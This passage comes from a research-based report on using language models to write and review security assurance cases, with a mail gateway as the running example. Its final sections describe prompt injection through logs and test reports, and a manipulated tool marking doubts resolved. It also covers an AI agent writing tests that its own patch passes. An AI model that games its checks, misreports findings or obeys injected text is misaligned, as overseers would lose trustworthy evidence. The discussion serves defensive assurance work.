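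There is no agreed list of the faults in these cases, so nobody can calculate what share of them each model found. A company most needs that figure before it can treat a review that finds no faults as evidence. The cases were also very small, with at most 76 elements each, compared with a 500-page document. Yu and colleagues included a recent case because the models might have seen older ones in training, but they accept that this does not remove the risk. All four models are now more than a year old, and their successors may review better, but the experiment gives no way to estimate how much better.

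### Leaving the reasoning to a logic engine

An LLM that reviews a case in ordinary language can reach a conclusion that does not follow from what it read. With the Clarissa tools, an LLM can do the smaller job of translating claims into logic, and conventional software then does the reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* lists the tools' developers as Honeywell, Adelard, the research institute SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas.

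*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example to illustrate three kinds of gap its tools are meant to catch. A father has to decide whether Tim, a college student, is a safe enough driver to take the father's teenage son to a football game. The first gap is a contradiction, because one claim is that Tim has had no accidents, but a testimonial mentions a minor one. The second is a mismatch between the evidence and the setting, since Tim's licence may come from a different state from the one where he will drive. The third is an omission, as the case contains nothing about the condition of his car.

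Software can compare statements only if they have a common form, so Clarissa records each one as an object, a property and an environment. In the claim that a drone's software is fit for purpose in its intended environment, the object is the software and the property is fitness for purpose. Engineers can enter these parts by hand, or an LLM can extract them. Adelard's editing program ASCE then converts the whole case into a logic program, and a reasoning engine called s(CASP) checks it. The engine can also give a readable explanation of why it could or could not prove a claim.

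*Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes a synthesis assistant that helps to build the case by assembling sub-cases from "theories". A theory is a reusable argument with conditions for its use, a list of the evidence that the user must supply, and the known defeaters. Experts can review it once, and engineers can then apply it in many cases. The assistant needs a formal claim, a description of the system, the theories, the possible defeaters and the available evidence. It works by logical rules, so it does not share an LLM's tendency to invent a plausible step.

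### One gateway claim in logic

For example, the gateway's coverage claim is that no attachment reaches an inbox without passing through the filter. The LLM might record the claim's object as attachments, its property as passing through the filter before delivery, and its environment as release 12 of the gateway with the current routing rules. An engineer should check this translation before anyone relies on it.

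The synthesis assistant then searches for a suitable theory. Suppose experts have written one for any system in which every item must pass a check. The theory requires a complete list of routes, a review of the routing rules and a test of each route. Its known defeaters include files the gateway cannot open and files it delivers when the filter fails to respond. The assistant applies the theory to the gateway's four routes and creates a sub-claim for each.

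ASCE turns the resulting argument into a rule, which in simplified form is

coverage ← routing reviewed, all routes tested, no other route, not defeated.

The commas mean "and", so the engine can prove coverage only if it can establish everything to the right of the arrow. It classifies each claim as true, false or unsupported.

| What the case contains | What the engine concludes about coverage |
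|---|---|
| Test results for three of the four routes | Unsupported, because the theory requires a test on each route |
| Test results for release 11 and a claim about release 12 | Unsupported, because the environments differ |
| An open doubt about whether very large files skip the filter | Unsupported until someone resolves the doubt |
| Proof that a very large file reached an inbox unscanned | False, because this directly contradicts the claim |

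A tired reviewer could miss any of these, particularly in a case with thousands of elements. The engine would find them every time if the translation was correct. But suppose the testers skipped nested archives on one route and noted this in their report, and the LLM translated the report as "all routes tested". The engine would make a valid inference from a false statement and mark the claim as supported.

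The arrangement's reliability therefore depends on the translation. Murugesan and colleagues describe the LLM support as "limited", and Varadarajan and colleagues report no accuracy figures for it. The tools' developers wrote both papers. They have tried Clarissa on realistic cases from aviation and nuclear power, but outsiders have yet to confirm how well it works.

"Complete" here also means only that the case meets every requirement in the theory. The engine checks for those requirements and cannot detect one that the experts left out. If they forgot that calendar invitations can carry files, the gateway's case would pass every check and still omit that route. Varadarajan and colleagues want each theory to list its defeaters exhaustively, but attack methods keep changing, so a security theory's list needs regular review to stay exhaustive.

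Clarissa may be most useful after the system changes. Varadarajan and colleagues simulated an update that made a program depend on log4j, a widely used logging library with a known vulnerability. Software that tracked the files behind each piece of evidence detected the change and reran the security analysis. The new result violated a required property, so the synthesis assistant generated a defeater and attached it to the affected claim. If an administrator let a payroll supplier's mail skip the filter, a similar setup could rerun the routing test and flag the coverage claim the same day.

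Engineers have to record the links between files, evidence and claims for this to work. Viger has tried instead having an LLM read a description of the change and suggest which parts of the case it affects. Engineers then don't have to maintain the links, but in early tests the method was effective only for tightly limited changes, such as replacing one pattern with another throughout a case. The LLM may also miss a critical element, and the company would then leave an outdated claim in place.

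### Measuring whether decisions improve

Few experiments have measured whether an LLM improves the decision to put a system into service. Viger's practitioner study comes closest because it involved people working on assurance cases, but it measured what they adopted, not whether they reached better conclusions. Yu and colleagues cite a critical review by Graydon and Lehman (2025), which found that the research did not yet show whether LLMs can do assurance work. Producing cases faster may also leave managers with a coherent case that nobody understands, a danger Bloomfield examines in *Understanding* (2026).

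A better experiment would plant known errors in assurance cases and have some reviewers work with an LLM and others without one. Suppose the cases contain 100 errors, and reviewers working alone find 60. The LLM finds 50, including 20 that the reviewers would have missed. If reviewers with the LLM still read as carefully as they would alone, the total found is 80. If they check only the passages it flags, they find at most 50, fewer than they would have found without it.

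The LLM is equally accurate in both outcomes, so testing it alone could not distinguish them. The researchers would also need to record how much time the reviewers spent on false objections and how often they approved a system they should have rejected. The cases would have to be unpublished so that no model could have been trained on them.

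## The objection that automation removes understanding

A security case for the gateway could pass every check in Clarissa even if none of the company's engineers could explain it. Some safety specialists would call that a failure, because they think much of a case's value comes from what people learn by building it. An engineer who has traced all four mail routes to support the coverage claim knows which one to close when the filter stops responding. If an LLM wrote the argument, that information may be in a long document that nobody on duty has read.

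### Two kinds of effort

In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025), who helps to build such tools, makes a careful version of this objection by distinguishing two types of struggle. In a "Type 1" struggle, people produce a good case because they had to work hard at it, and they gain understanding along the way. In a "Type 2" struggle, they produce a good case despite the difficulty, so they would lose nothing if a tool removed the difficulty. He also allows for a third type, in which people struggle and the case is still poor.

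Renumbering the claims in the gateway's assurance case after a new release is Type 2 work, while deciding whether 10,000 old malicious files resemble what the attacker will send next is Type 1. Many jobs mix the two. For example, copying test results into the case is dull, but an engineer doing it might notice that one mail route has no result.

Bloomfield connects Type 1 effort with FP4, one of the fundamental principles by which Britain's nuclear regulator assesses safety. Under FP4, an operator must demonstrate that it understands its hazards and their control. Bloomfield treats the safety case as a way to do this, and for security he replaces hazards with threats. By this standard, an LLM could list every threat to the gateway correctly and the case would still fall short, because the list would not show that the people who run the gateway understand those threats. An inspector could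 learn more by asking them what happens to a file if the filter restarts halfway through scanning it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give assurance three purposes: helping developers make the system safe, giving outside evaluators a basis for approval, and showing those who deploy the system why they can trust it and under what conditions. An accurate document can serve evaluators and deployers no matter who wrote it, but developers benefit mainly from doing the reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards of assurance. They recommend the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that a proof is valuable because it suggests doubts, not because it compels belief. A fluent case that its owners put no effort into could easily compel belief instead of suggesting doubts.

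### Graydon and Lehman's search for evidence

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific evidence to support the enthusiasm for these tools. They found 14 works, of which seven proposed using LLMs to write arguments, six to suggest defeaters and four to put arguments into formal logic, with some proposing more than one use. Eight of the 14 tested how well the idea worked, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown it to be effective.

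Four works quizzed an LLM about the notation, for example on what elements a goal structure contains. The answers are in manuals on the web, and someone who can recite them may still be unable to argue that an aircraft is safe. Six works checked whether an LLM could reproduce what people had written. In one, the LLM looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had listed. But the models may have seen the published examples in training, and the examples were small academic ones that left out much of what real certification requires. Other tests compared models or prompts, which can show which one is best but not whether it is good enough.

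Graydon and Lehman are more concerned about the effect on engineers. An engineer who used to write the argument now supervises a tool that writes it, which is a different task, and nobody knows how well people do it. They argue that the hard part of an assurance case is thinking, which no tool can take over, so most of what automation could save is typing. Automation may also make the thinking harder to do properly and more tempting to skip. They list 14 questions for experiments to answer, including whether engineers would still notice evidence against a claim and whether certification would cost less overall.

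They also ask what baseline the LLM should have to outperform. If it works by learning common patterns of argument and common defeaters, the company could instead give its engineers those patterns and a checklist. A two-page list of the ways mail filters fail might raise many of the same doubts, and a trial that compared the LLM only with unaided engineers would not show this.

Part of the critique assumes that LLMs reproduce patterns without regard for truth. That view is harder to defend now that models have found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. But better models don't resolve the concern about people, because engineers have less incentive to do the reasoning themselves as LLMs do more of it well.

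### Starting from a machine's answer

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, tries to calculate what is lost when an engineer reviews an AI's hazard analysis instead of writing one. Suppose the engineer would find 85 per cent of the hazards alone, and the AI finds 65 per cent. Siddique assumes that the AI's way of dividing up the problem keeps only 80 per cent of the possible hazards in view, and that checking the AI's list leaves 30 per cent of the engineer's effort for searching beyond it. Engineers keep 70 per cent of the findings that the AI did not share, and managers cut the available time to 60 per cent. Together, the engineer and the AI find

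0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68,

or 68 per cent of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer writes an analysis first and then asks the AI for gaps, the figure is about 90 per cent.

Siddique acknowledges that these inputs are illustrative, and the conclusions depend heavily on them. The 90 per cent leaves out any cut in time. If a tighter schedule made the engineer find 15 per cent fewer hazards in the first pass, the total would be about 81 per cent, which is also worse than working alone. A better AI would reverse the other result. By the same formula, reviewing the AI's list would beat working alone once the AI found more than about 84 per cent of the hazards by itself. (The paper gives 74 per cent, which does not follow from the formula.)

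An experiment on code review supports part of the theory. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and asked 29 developers to review them. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a complete list of the planted problems, presented as machine-generated. Developers kept 89 per cent of the problems that GPT-4 raised, and those given a list mostly focused on the code it flagged. With GPT-4's help, they found more minor problems but did not find a greater number of serious ones. Neither GPT-4's review nor the complete list saved them time.

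The lists therefore narrowed the search, as Siddique would expect, but did not measurably reduce the number of serious problems that developers found. The longest program had only 528 lines, so a developer could read all of it. Someone reviewing a 500-page case has more reason to read only the parts the tool flags. Developers may also like working this way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, generally preferred to receive the LLM's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

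### When the advice is wrong

Medicine has the most controlled evidence on how professionals respond to bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. The AI was simulated, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians also deferred to a real LLM when it was wrong.

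Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, applies such findings to the review of nuclear safety documents, though he acknowledges that direct evidence there is limited. He distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss something because the tool did not flag it. A reviewer of the gateway's case would make an error of commission by accepting an LLM's false statement that the company has tested every mail route, and an error of omission by overlooking a missing route that the LLM did not flag. Slow reviews leave more time to catch both, but Stein expects reviewers to check less after the tool has been right for months. Adding people may not help, since in one experiment he cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

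Checking also takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when it took extra effort. To check one citation in the gateway's case, a reviewer has to open the test report and work out whether it supports the claim.

AI advice can still help on average. In a study of clinicians that Stein cites, an accurate model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. Even with the smaller gain, clinicians would be more accurate on average if fewer than about one case in five came with biased advice. An average improvement is less reassuring for a security case, because an attacker needs only one route that both the tool and the reviewer missed.

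Other studies suggest that over-reliance is avoidable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited their work, and the studies that found over-reliance under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes physicians wrote with and without the chatbot's help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, which counts against a rule that people must always go first.

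### Learning less while finishing the job

A team can make the right decision with a tool's help and still know too little about its system afterwards. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with 52 software developers. Those who used AI during a learning task scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it, and did not finish the task significantly faster. The lowest scores came from people who had delegated the work to the AI.

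The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Participants' scoring rate rose by 1.95 without AI and by 1.32 when AI help was cheap, but the difference could be due to chance.

Results from studies of learners can apply to assurance engineers, even though these engineers are usually experienced. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats being a learner as dependent on both the person and the subject, and counts a professional using an unfamiliar software library as one. An engineer who has just joined the gateway team is in the same position, and may not notice any loss of understanding. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

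### What defenders of automation can reply

A model that raises objections may make people think harder. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to the claims in an engineering project's report. They missed the defeater he considered most important but found the class it belonged to, and he found their different assumptions about scope useful. He also found the search somewhat addictive, and warns that it can displace thinking. This is another reason for engineers to look for defeaters themselves before asking a model. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its advice.

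Even a tool's mistakes can show engineers where to look. Bloomfield also had Gemini Pro translate 285 real assurance claims into simple logical statements, and the translations lost or changed the meaning of 36 of them (13 per cent). He suggests that claims that are hard to translate are probably complex and need attention. The company would benefit only if an engineer compared the translations with the originals.

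Defenders can also point out that many existing cases fall far short of the critics' ideal. Engineers may copy an old case, change the names and learn very little. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which Feakins and colleagues cite, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paper exercise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes a wider criticism that safety cases give false assurance because people find them so hard to write and review well. If the gateway's present case is a lightly edited copy of the supplier's, using an LLM would remove little understanding. It could make the copying harder to spot, though, because an LLM would correct the wrong product names that often reveal a copied case to a reviewer.

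Finally, a tool that does the clerical work could free time for judgement. If the company builds its case from theories that experts have already reviewed, Bloomfield wants reviewers to concentrate on understanding those theories and checking whether they apply. He calls the rest "knitting". Bloomfield and Rushby favour more automation partly because cases now need frequent updates. Whether engineers benefit depends on how the company uses the time saved. If a tool cuts an update from 200 hours to 120, the company can spend the other 80 on attacking the filter, or managers can shorten the schedule, as Siddique expects them to.

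### An experiment that would separate the views

Researchers could give teams of engineers the same unpublished design for a gateway, with 20 planted flaws, and ask each team to build a security case and recommend whether to put the gateway into service. One group of teams would use a checklist of common defeaters and no LLM, which would address Graydon and Lehman's question about alternatives. A second group would start from an LLM's draft, and a third would write their own arguments before using the LLM. All the teams would have the same deadline. Before the experiment, the researchers should run the LLM alone to learn which flaws it misses, since over-reliance would do the most harm on those flaws.

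Six weeks later, each team would take a test without the LLM or the document. The test could cover which claims would fail if the company added a second mail server, and where to look first after a particular infection. Assessors would mark the answers without knowing which group each team was in.

| Teams with the LLM, compared with the checklist group | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
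| Find more flaws and know as much later | The LLM mainly removed clerical effort |
| Find more flaws and know more later | Its objections made people think harder |
| Find more flaws but know less later | The LLM did work that people used to learn from |
| Find no more flaws and know less later | The objection is right, and nothing makes up for the loss |

Such an experiment would be expensive. If the effect on later knowledge were as large as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, each group would need roughly 30 teams for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Three groups with three people per team would require about 270 engineers. Testing 90 engineers individually would be cheaper, but it would not measure what teammates learn from one another.

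If the teams with the LLM found more flaws but knew less later, the right decision would depend on the system. A company might accept that result for equipment that stays the same for ten years and has a simple shutdown. But the gateway's filter changes every quarter, and its attackers can change their methods overnight. Engineers who no longer understood the gateway would need the LLM again for each change, and would struggle to notice its mistakes.

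## What would justify trust in the assurance tool

Suppose an LLM reads the gateway's test reports and writes in the security case that the company has tested all four mail routes. If the company relies on that statement, its case must also claim that the LLM reads test reports correctly. That claim needs evidence too, perhaps a trial in which the LLM read 200 reports. If another LLM marked the trial, the case must also claim that the second LLM marks correctly. Philosophers call this a regress, because each answer raises a new question of the same kind.

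Much of the disagreement about machine learning in assurance is about where this regress can stop. Engineers who prefer guards to trained models will want it to stop at something they understand, such as a short program that checks the LLM's output. Those who accept test results as evidence about a filter may also accept them as evidence about an assurance tool.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, distinguishes producing evidence from certifying it. An LLM can point to the page of a report that lists the tested routes, and an engineer can read that page. If the LLM also decides that the page is good enough, the company has only what Dykstra calls "self-attestation". The paper is conceptual and does not measure how much this separation helps in practice.

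### How engineers qualify conventional tools

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before LLMs existed. They use compilers to turn source code into machine code and other programs to test the result, and a fault in any of these tools can leave a fault in the aircraft. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, therefore requires tool qualification, and its companion DO-330 explains how to do it. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C on the purpose of qualification, which is to ensure that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it eliminates, reduces or automates. A qualified tool can still have faults, as the manual process did.

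How much evidence engineers need depends on what a faulty tool could do. A compiler can insert an error into a correct program, while a test tool can only miss an existing error, which other checks may still catch. Rapita Systems sets out the tool qualification levels used in aviation, which run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. UL (2024) describes the tool classes in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and OneSpin's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification* covers the standard for road vehicles.

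| Standard | Tool that can insert an error | Tool that can only miss an error |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 (aircraft) | TQL-1 for the most critical software, TQL-4 for the least | TQL-4 or TQL-5 if engineers drop other checks because of its results |
| IEC 61508 (industrial systems) | Class T3 | Class T2 |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Impact level TI2 | Impact level TI2 |

ISO 26262 treats both kinds of tool alike at this stage, then requires engineers to assess whether anyone would notice a wrong output. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials*, they must qualify a tool if they have only medium or low confidence that they would prevent or detect its errors, but not if their confidence is high.

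Aviation has a similar exemption. *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a discussion paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), explains that a tool that could insert errors needs no qualification if somebody verifies its output independently of the tool. FAS also considers whether engineers must qualify the tools they used to build or verify another tool. They must if the other tool is at TQL-1 to TQL-4 and nobody verifies their output, but not if the other tool is at TQL-5. The regress therefore ends after a few steps, either at an output that somebody has checked or at a tool whose errors could do little harm by themselves.

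### Why a language model fits badly

Qualification evidence is useful only if the tool behaves in service as it did in the trial. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a conventional program verifier, notes that DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 all assume that a verification tool gives the same output for the same input. An LLM may not, because it usually generates text partly at random. Turning off this randomness helps, but the output may still depend on which other requests the server is processing, and the supplier may update the model without notice.

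The company can save each output so that reviewers can see the text the company relied on. This makes the security case auditable but gives no assurance about the next output.

Frequent updates are another obstacle. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that the standards require engineers to requalify each new version of a tool, which is slow and expensive. The company already has a similar problem with its filter, whose supplier may release new versions faster than anyone can finish attacking them. The paper recommends that regulators look for lighter procedures for fine-tuned versions of a model.

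It is also hard to specify what the tool should do. Engineers can test a compiler against the definition of its programming language, but nobody has an equally complete definition of a weak step in an argument. The company has the same difficulty with its filter.

Finally, the existing categories were not written for arguments. An LLM that drafts the gateway's case cannot put a fault into the gateway's code, so by DO-178C's criteria it does not insert errors. But if it falsely states that all four routes passed their tests, the company could skip a test as a result and leave a fault in service. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 tool qualification document* explains that DO-330 applies to any field whose own standard defines the criteria. A security standard that adopted DO-330 would need a category for tools that can insert an error into the argument.

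### Four possible answers

If the company cannot qualify the LLM in the usual way, it has four other options, which it can combine. Each supports a different kind of security claim.

| Answer | What the company has to show | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each output with a simpler tool | The checker works and tests what the claim states | This input crashes the program; this proof is valid; each listed route has a test result | It cannot find what the LLM left out |
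| Measure the tool on seeded flaws | The miss rate for this version and this kind of flaw | A search that finds at least 80 per cent of such flaws found none | Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones |
| Use diverse tools | How often the tools miss the same flaws | Fewer flaws remain than after one search | The tools may share blind spots |
| Limit the tool to advice | Staff do the whole job without relying on it | Only what the staff's own work supports | Staff may come to rely on it anyway |

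### Checking each output

An engineer can check a proof or a reported crash without trusting the tool that produced it. For example, an LLM might propose a property that should hold every time a loop in the code repeats, and a conventional verifier then tries to prove it. If the LLM is wrong, the proof fails and the false statement never enters the assurance case. An engineer still has to decide whether the property matters for security, since it could be true but irrelevant.

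Trusting the checker also requires evidence. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports that tools for proving properties of software have rarely been qualified. A small checker should still be much easier to qualify than an LLM, because it does one defined job and always gives the same answer for the same input.

The LLM must not control how its work is checked. In one of Dykstra's examples, an AI agent writes a patch for a security flaw and then writes tests that the patch passes. Those tests may cover only the cases the patch was written to handle. Dykstra recommends checking the patch with an existing set of tests that the agent did not write and cannot change, and keeping the approval rules and logs outside the agent's control.

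A trustworthy checker can also check the wrong property. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this with 64 synthetic records of decisions by AI agents. The question was whether each record contained enough to establish facts such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. Eight records were complete, and in the other 56 Solozobov had removed or contradicted something important. The table shows how many records each check approved.

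| What the check required | Records approved | Approved wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A trace of the agent's steps | 56 | 48 |
| A record in a valid format | 56 | 48 |
| A signed or tamper-evident log entry | 40 | 32 |
| Four kinds of document, all present | 8 | 0 |
| A pass from the validator for that type of record | 8 | 0 |
| Evidence for each required fact | 8 | 0 |

Solozobov reports that the weakest checks were wrong on 75 per cent of all cases. The error rate among their approvals is more useful to a company that relies on those approvals, and it was 86 per cent (48 of 56). But seven-eighths of the records were deliberately made defective, so neither percentage predicts how often such checks would fail on real records.

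The last check, Solozobov's own, made no wrong approvals but judged only 56 per cent of the individual facts correctly. It could therefore reject a bad record and still mislead an engineer about what was missing. Solozobov also wrote the cases and the marking rules, and did not test an LLM as a checker. Still, the benchmark shows convincingly that the presence of a log is weak evidence about its contents.

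The same mistake could undermine the gateway's quarantine claim. Suppose a signed log entry shows that someone released a file at 10.42 but does not identify who approved the release. A checker that looks only for a signature would accept the entry. To support the claim, the checker has to find an approver and confirm that they had permission at the time.

### Measuring the tool

No checker can confirm that an LLM's list of problems is complete, but the company can plant flaws in copies of its security case or code and count how many the LLM finds. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the LLM misses at most 5 per cent of such flaws, the company would need it to find all 59 of 59 planted flaws. If it found 45 of 50, the estimated miss rate would be 10 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

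Because an LLM's output varies, the company should also run each test several times. Suppose the LLM finds 70 per cent of the planted flaws on average. It might have a 70 per cent chance of finding any flaw on each run, in which case three runs would miss only 2.7 per cent. Or it might find the same 70 per cent every time, in which case even a hundred runs would miss 30 per cent. The company cannot tell from a single run which is true.

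Bloomfield's trial of translating assurance claims into logic, which tools such as Clarissa depend on, shows how hard such a test can be to grade. Gemini Pro reduced each of 285 claims to a subject, a verb and an object, then turned the result back into English. The claims were then sorted into three groups based on how the new English compared with the original.

| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
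| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning lost or changed | 36 | 13% |

At that error rate, a case with 40 claims would contain about five bad translations. Many of the losses were qualifiers that did not fit the simple form. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". A similar loss in the gateway's case could turn "all attachments under 50 megabytes pass through the filter" into a claim about all attachments. These results come from early 2025, and a newer model with a richer logical form would probably do better.

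Translating back into English can expose a missing qualifier, but it can also hide an error. It mainly tests whether the new English sentence agrees with the logical statement, and both may differ from the original. Bloomfield's example is the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture", which has no verb. The model has to add one, and could add "is adequate" when the author meant "is performed". The back-translation would then state that the assessment is adequate, and a reviewer could easily accept this because it reads like a fuller version of the original. The 249 translations that appeared to keep their meaning may therefore include unnoticed errors.

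Bloomfield recommends sending incomplete sentences to a person before translation and forbidding abbreviations that are not in the source. The company could also test the logic by deleting the result for one mail route. If the engine still marks the coverage claim as supported, there is an error in the translation or the rules, even if the English reads well.

### Estimating what two models missed

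A second model may find problems that the first missed, and the overlap between their lists can help estimate how many both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations, by tagging and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose one model lists 30 valid defeaters for the gateway's case, another lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first model found 18 of the second model's 24, or 75 per cent. If it also found 75 per cent of all the defeaters that exist, the total is

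n₁n₂/m = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the overlap. The models found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different defeaters between them, so the estimate is that four remain.

Bloomfield tried this with the defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini Pro listed for an engineering project. The full lists, with about 40 defeaters, gave an estimated total of about 70. The 20 most important defeaters, which Bloomfield calls "fat fish", gave an estimate of about 30. Bloomfield describes the exercise as speculative and the figures as "not meaningful", though they hint at a possible method. The calculation left out security defeaters, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a security case.

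One difficulty is deciding whether two defeaters are the same. For example, ChatGPT's output included the general defeater that too much abstraction in a model of the system could conceal defects, while Gemini Pro's applied this problem to one particular model. If reviewers of the gateway's lists rejected three loose matches of this kind, the overlap would fall from 18 to 15 and the estimated total would rise from 40 to 48. Invented defeaters would also inflate the estimate, because they lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap.

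Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose both models miss 20 defeaters because neither takes into account that calendar invitations can carry files. The true total is then 60, but the lists and their overlap are unchanged, so the formula still gives 40. Such blind spots can be widespread. In the 2024 study *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, all 37 LLMs answered the same 160 of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions wrongly, so comparing those models could not have revealed that they had all missed something.

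### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The same dependence reduces the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of flaws. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the miss rate of each reviewer. With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 per cent. The second reviewer reduces the misses from 20 per cent to 12, when the company might have expected 4.

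The correlation also makes the estimate of remaining flaws too low. Out of 100 flaws, each reviewer finds 80, and 72 of these are on both lists, so together they find 88. The formula puts the total at 80 × 80 / 72 ≈ 89. The company would conclude that about one flaw remains, when there are 12.

Researchers have measured how often LLMs make the same mistakes, though not yet in a form that fits this calculation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in a set of 71 models and 42 per cent in a set of 349. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more, but models from different companies did not always err independently. One model from Google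 and one from Writer gave the same answer to over 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, so adding a second tool may help less when the tools are more accurate. For example, if two tools each miss 5 per cent of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.8, together they miss about 4 per cent. Two independent tools that each miss 20 per cent also miss 4 per cent together.

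Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose dissimilar models from a set of 38 newer ones. They used a compression program to measure how many patterns two models' writing shared, then compared the models' errors on ten unrelated tests. Their measure of shared error is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 at the maximum. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the models' writing made almost no difference. A company could use this method to choose a second model, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

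None of these figures can be substituted for ρ in the formula. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both are wrong, while the formula requires how often both miss a flaw. The company can measure that directly by giving both tools the same planted flaws and counting the ones neither finds. It may gain more by pairing an LLM with fuzzing or an experienced engineer than with another LLM, though it should measure those pairs too. Dykstra warns that two models with the same prompts, tools, data and organisational incentives provide redundancy without real separation.

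### Limiting the tool to advice

The simplest way to avoid the regress is never to use the tool's output as evidence. An LLM can suggest defeaters, and engineers can investigate them and record only those they confirm. Yu and colleagues similarly concluded from their experiments that LLMs can help people review an assurance case but cannot yet replace them. DO-178C also allows this use. *FTP 1055 Rev 3* confirms that a tool needs no qualification if nobody uses it to show compliance with an objective.

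The company can test whether a tool only gives advice by imagining that all the tool's output were deleted. If any claim would lose its support, the tool was providing evidence. Similarly, if engineers took 100 hours to review the case before they had the LLM and now take 40, they are probably relying on it for part of the review, even if the procedure limits it to advice. Engineers can come to over-rely on the tool without anyone deciding to change the procedure.

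To claim that the review was complete, the company needs evidence about how well its engineers find flaws, with or without the LLM. The LLM's advice cannot support that claim.

### When someone attacks the tool

Tool qualification deals mainly with accidental errors, but a security tool also faces attackers. Dykstra describes four targets for attack: the system's goals, its evidence, its authority and the people who supervise it. These are examples for the gateway.

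| Target | Example |
|---|---|
| Goals | A tool told to reduce the number of alarms learns to suppress a noisy one that matters |
| Evidence | An attacker avoids the few kinds of event that the monitor records |
| Authority | A manipulated tool uses its permission to edit the case and marks a doubt as resolved |
| Supervisors | An attacker causes hundreds of harmless alarms, so that a tired analyst dismisses the real one |

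The criminal group in the threat model writes the messages that the gateway receives, and parts of those messages end up in logs and incident reports. If an LLM reads these files to update the security case, a prompt injection could make it record an infection as a false alarm. A supplier could also hide instructions in a test report. The main protection is to limit the LLM's permissions, as with the LLM that reads covering messages. It should be unable to change the case, and engineers should check its conclusions against the original files. The company can test this arrangement by putting a harmless instruction in a copy of a report and checking whether the LLM follows it.

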